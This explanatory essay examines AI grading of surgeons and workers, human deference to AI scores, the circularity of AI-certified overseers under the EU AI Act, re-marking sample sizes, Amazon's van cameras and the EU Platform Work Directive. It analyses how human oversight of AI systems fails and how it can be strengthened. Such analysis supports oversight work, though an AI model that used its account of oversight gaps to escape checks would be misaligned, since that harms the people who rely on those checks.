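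This is a problem for Dr A, whose protection in a screening arrangement is an examiner who knows that the software failed the video. It may also affect strong candidates in written exams. The University of Cambridge reports that AI systems tend to pull essay marks towards the middle, so an essay worth 75 out of 100 gets several points too few and one worth 50 gets several too many. If reviewers are slowest to correct AI marks that are too low, the best students would lose the most points.

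The experiment was a short online survey with one exercise per teacher and no real student. A tired examiner grading an hour of ambiguous video might defer to the AI more, or might grade more carefully because someone's career depended on it. A registered follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, is planned with about 1,500 teachers and would test whether extra cues help them tell good AI grades from bad ones.

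### Green's critique and later tests

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the researcher Ben Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking that such policies require. Green also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because the promise of a human check reassures people and lets agencies avoid responsibility. Green would instead make an agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

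It is difficult to test whether AI recommendations improve people's decisions because some outcomes are never observed. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Likewise, a board never learns how a surgeon it failed would have operated. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a way around this problem, which is to randomly choose the cases in which the judge receives an algorithm's recommendation. Researchers still can't calculate the judge's error rate, but they can estimate how much the recommendation changes it.

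In the American bail trial that the paper analyses, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. This supports Green's doubts about adding algorithms, but keeping the judge still prevented some mistakes. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, the algorithm alone would have been wrong more often than the judge and needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. The review also describes research in which human judges struggled with high-risk defendants and a statistical model did better, so a human reviewer won't always improve on an algorithm.

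A board could run the same kind of trial by randomly choosing which examiners see the AI score. It would need a separate panel's verdict or patients' later outcomes to tell whether the score had helped.

### What changes when the human marks first

Deference is hard to notice because it looks like agreement. In the second-rater example, the examiner and the grader agree on 68% of videos and are both wrong on 4%. Suppose the examiner sees the grader's verdict first and copies it for half the videos. They would then agree on 84% of videos and both be wrong on 12%. The board would see agreement improve while the number of surgeons with an undetected wrong verdict rose from 40 to 120.

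This copying can't happen if the examiner has to enter a mark before seeing the AI score. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) therefore suggests holding back the AI system's decision until the end. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), university teaching assistants described working this way when they used AI suggestions for feedback on essays. They preferred the AI to be too critical because they found it easier to check a false alarm than to find a fault it had missed. The Greek teachers left harsh marks in place, possibly because they had seen them before forming their own opinion. The teaching assistants reported their preference in interviews, which don't show how many false alarms they caught.

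Professionals don't always make better decisions when they form an opinion before seeing the AI's. A review of lung scan studies, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, found that radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more nodules when they read the scan before seeing the AI results, but they took longer. Only two studies made that comparison. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, participants seemed to do better when they saw the AI's output first.

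| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who consulted AI second | 82% |
| Clinicians who consulted AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who consulted AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI system was better at these cases than the unaided clinicians, so its influence often helped. Forming an opinion before consulting AI helps most when the AI is wrong, and can be a handicap when the AI is right and the person won't change their mind.

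*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from an earlier experiment. Letting people decide first can improve how they use AI advice overall, but doesn't necessarily help them recognise which advice is good.

When a board awards a certificate, the best reason to have the human mark first is that the board gets two separate opinions to compare. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes sending a question to a second, perhaps more senior, person when the human and AI marks differ widely. *From free association to free parameters* recommends much the same for psychologists who score patients' stories. The human scores first, the AI system scores second, and someone investigates gaps of two points or more. Either rater could be wrong, so the AI system also helps catch human mistakes.

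A board that uses both human and AI graders has to decide how much weight to give each score. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), one human and two AI raters gave more reliable scores than three AI raters, but one human and one AI rater gave the most reliable scores of the three groups. The second AI rater lowered reliability because a simple average then gave the AI raters two-thirds of the weight. A board that added a second AI grader as a precaution could therefore make its scores less reliable.

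### The circularity argument

The EU's AI Act will require competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Article 14, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, recognise the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in education and at work.

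If AI systems also certify that competence, there seems to be a circle:

1. An AI grader is safe to use only if competent people oversee it.
2. AI graders will certify that those people are competent.
3. People whom a grader has certified can't be relied on to notice its mistakes.

The oversight would then depend on the system it is supposed to check.

The first premise is partly true. Developers can also test a grader before anyone uses it, and hospitals can compare its scores with patients' outcomes. But someone has to interpret the results and decide when to stop using the grader. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the system's output takes effect.

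The second premise is not yet true of surgery. It also confuses surgical skill with the ability to oversee an AI system, which is the competence Article 26 is about. An excellent surgeon may know nothing about the data that developers used to train the system. Institutions risk accepting a surgical certificate as proof of both kinds of competence.

How much an overseer's certificate matters will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options that range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might cover only whether the overseer has a certificate. In an experiment, testers could mix videos with known wrong grades into the overseer's ordinary work and count how many of the wrong grades the overseer catches. That would test the overseer's ability without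 relying on a certificate from the AI grader.

The third premise is too strong, but it is partly right. Suppose half of 100 surgeons would notice when a colleague cuts before identifying the ducts. If the grader penalises pauses, it might pass 60% of these careful surgeons and 80% of the others. Of the 70 it certifies, 30 would notice the mistake, so their share falls from 50% to 43%. The certified group is a worse check on the grader than the original group, but still a useful one. Surgeons also learn from patients and colleagues after they qualify.

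One safeguard is to have a different AI grader certify the overseers, which helps if the two graders make different mistakes. If their developers trained them on the same videos or the same experts' ratings, the second may repeat many of the first one's errors.

Another response is to have people mark a random sample of the same work. This removes the circularity as long as the board chooses those markers by means other than the AI's grades, such as an exam marked by people and their patients' outcomes. The board wouldn't need many markers, but they would have to do enough marking to stay in practice.

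Defenders of AI grading can also reply that human certification is already circular, because surgeons certify surgeons whom other surgeons certified, and those examiners make plenty of mistakes too. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats human certification as a secure foundation. But a surgeon who learns from dozens of colleagues encounters many different sets of mistakes, while a widely used grader has only one set. The circularity argument is therefore a good reason to stop a grader from selecting its own overseers, but not to reject AI grading altogether.

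### How many grades to re-mark

Human-marked samples are useful only if they are large enough. Suppose 2% of a grader's verdicts are seriously wrong, which is about the share of wrong passes in the earlier example of a hospital using AI to pick out surgeons for review. If p is the share of wrong verdicts and people re-mark n verdicts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong verdict is:

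1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 149, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 95%. With 148 re-marks it is just under 95%, so 149 is the smallest sample that reaches 95%.

Finding one serious error shows that the grader makes such errors, but it is little evidence of how often. Graders with very different error rates would probably all make at least one error in a sample of the same size.

| True share of wrong verdicts | Chance that 149 re-marks include at least one | Average number found |
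|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 95% | 3 |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 15 |

If a board found one wrong verdict in 149, its best estimate of the error rate would be 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 3.7%. Among 10,000 certificates, between 2 and 370 could therefore be wrong. To measure an error rate of about 2% to within 1 percentage point, the board would need roughly 750 re-marks. Finding no errors in 149 would be more informative, because it suggests that the true rate is probably below 2%.

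This assumes that the reviewers who re-mark the videos are always right. About 146 of the 149 verdicts would be correct, and a reviewer who is right 81% of the time, as the Japanese urologists may have been, would wrongly dispute about 28 of those and catch two or three of the real errors. The board would do better to look for specific faults that experts can point to in the video, such as cutting before identifying the ducts, and to have several experts discuss each disputed case.

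The sample also has to be random. Videos from surgeons who appeal can reveal errors, but not how common errors are among everyone else. Even a random sample may include too few videos from a small group to measure how often the grader is wrong about its members. If a tenth of surgeons are left-handed, for example, only about 15 of the 149 videos would be theirs.

### Cameras in delivery vans

Delivery drivers already work under continuous AI monitoring. In early 2021, Amazon began installing cameras made by Netradyne in the vans that deliver its packages in the United States. Each has four lenses covering the road, the driver and the sides of the van. Fortune (2023) reports that the cameras record all the time and flag 16 kinds of safety violation, such as speeding and distracted driving. They were still monitoring drivers in November 2026, according to *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's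 "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026), an opinion article critical of Amazon.

Most of Amazon's delivery drivers work for small companies that contract with it. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) reports that each event the cameras flagged counted towards a driver's weekly rating, which ran from "fantastic" to "poor", and towards the company's own score. One company owner said Amazon paid an extra 15 cents a package for a fantastic score. That would be $3,000 a week for a company delivering 20,000 packages.

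Vice spoke to six drivers and one company owner, who described two kinds of error. Sometimes the camera flagged events that hadn't happened. It mistook yield signs for stop signs, and flagged a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. At other times it detected a real event but attributed it to the wrong person. The system recorded an event when a van was 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front, about 8 metres at 30 miles an hour. If another car cut in that close, the system recorded the event against the van's driver.

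Blaming the wrong person is harder to fix with a better camera, because the measurement may already be accurate. A system that grades surgeons could also correctly detect heavy bleeding but blame the surgeon for a patient's clotting problem. Even a few such events can matter. Companies with a fantastic score typically had no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips, and being cut off by another driver once every 20 trips would be enough to reach that number.

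Amazon replied that the cameras made driving safer, and said accidents had fallen by 48%, stop sign and signal violations by 77%, and distracted driving by 75%. It also told Vice that employees manually reviewed every appealed event. The company owner said appeals were futile because they took so much work and rarely succeeded. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*, Amazon called some of the reporting misleading and said the cameras never affected drivers' base pay, though the delivery companies could change their bonuses.

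The fall in accidents is the strongest part of Amazon's case, because fewer crashes would benefit drivers and everyone else on the road. The falls in violations are weaker evidence, since drivers can learn to avoid recorded violations without driving more safely. Some told Vice that they now stopped twice at junctions, once for the camera and once where they could see the traffic. Others covered the camera with stickers. A critical report in the AI Incident Database says Amazon didn't explain how it gathered its figures from before the cameras were installed, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Vice's interviews with seven people can show that errors happen, but not how often.

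The cameras may have both prevented accidents and unfairly cost some drivers money. A hospital that scored every operation could likewise make surgery safer while treating some surgeons unfairly, and it couldn't tell from good overall results whether individual surgeons' scores were right.

### What the EU Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates this kind of monitoring, but only for people who find work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU find work this way. The directive wouldn't cover Amazon's American drivers or a surgeon whose hospital scores their operations, but it is a useful model for both.

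Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, including how the systems judge their performance. They must not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. At least every two years, they must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. They must also have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the systems, and protect those staff from dismissal for doing so.

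Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close their account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of significant decisions, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. These rules might have helped the drivers in Los Angeles and Texas, who said they couldn't get a proper answer about events they disputed.

Mistaken suspensions seem common enough to justify the effort. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared, which is roughly one in seven of all respondents. Having a person decide might prevent some of these mistakes, but the Greek experiment suggests it won't prevent many if that person sees the algorithm's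 decision first and has little time to question it.

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which the 27 member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before, without Lithuania. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published draft laws.

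Older laws still give workers in the other 23 countries some protection. In August 2026, before the Netherlands had put the directive into national law, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to suspend drivers.
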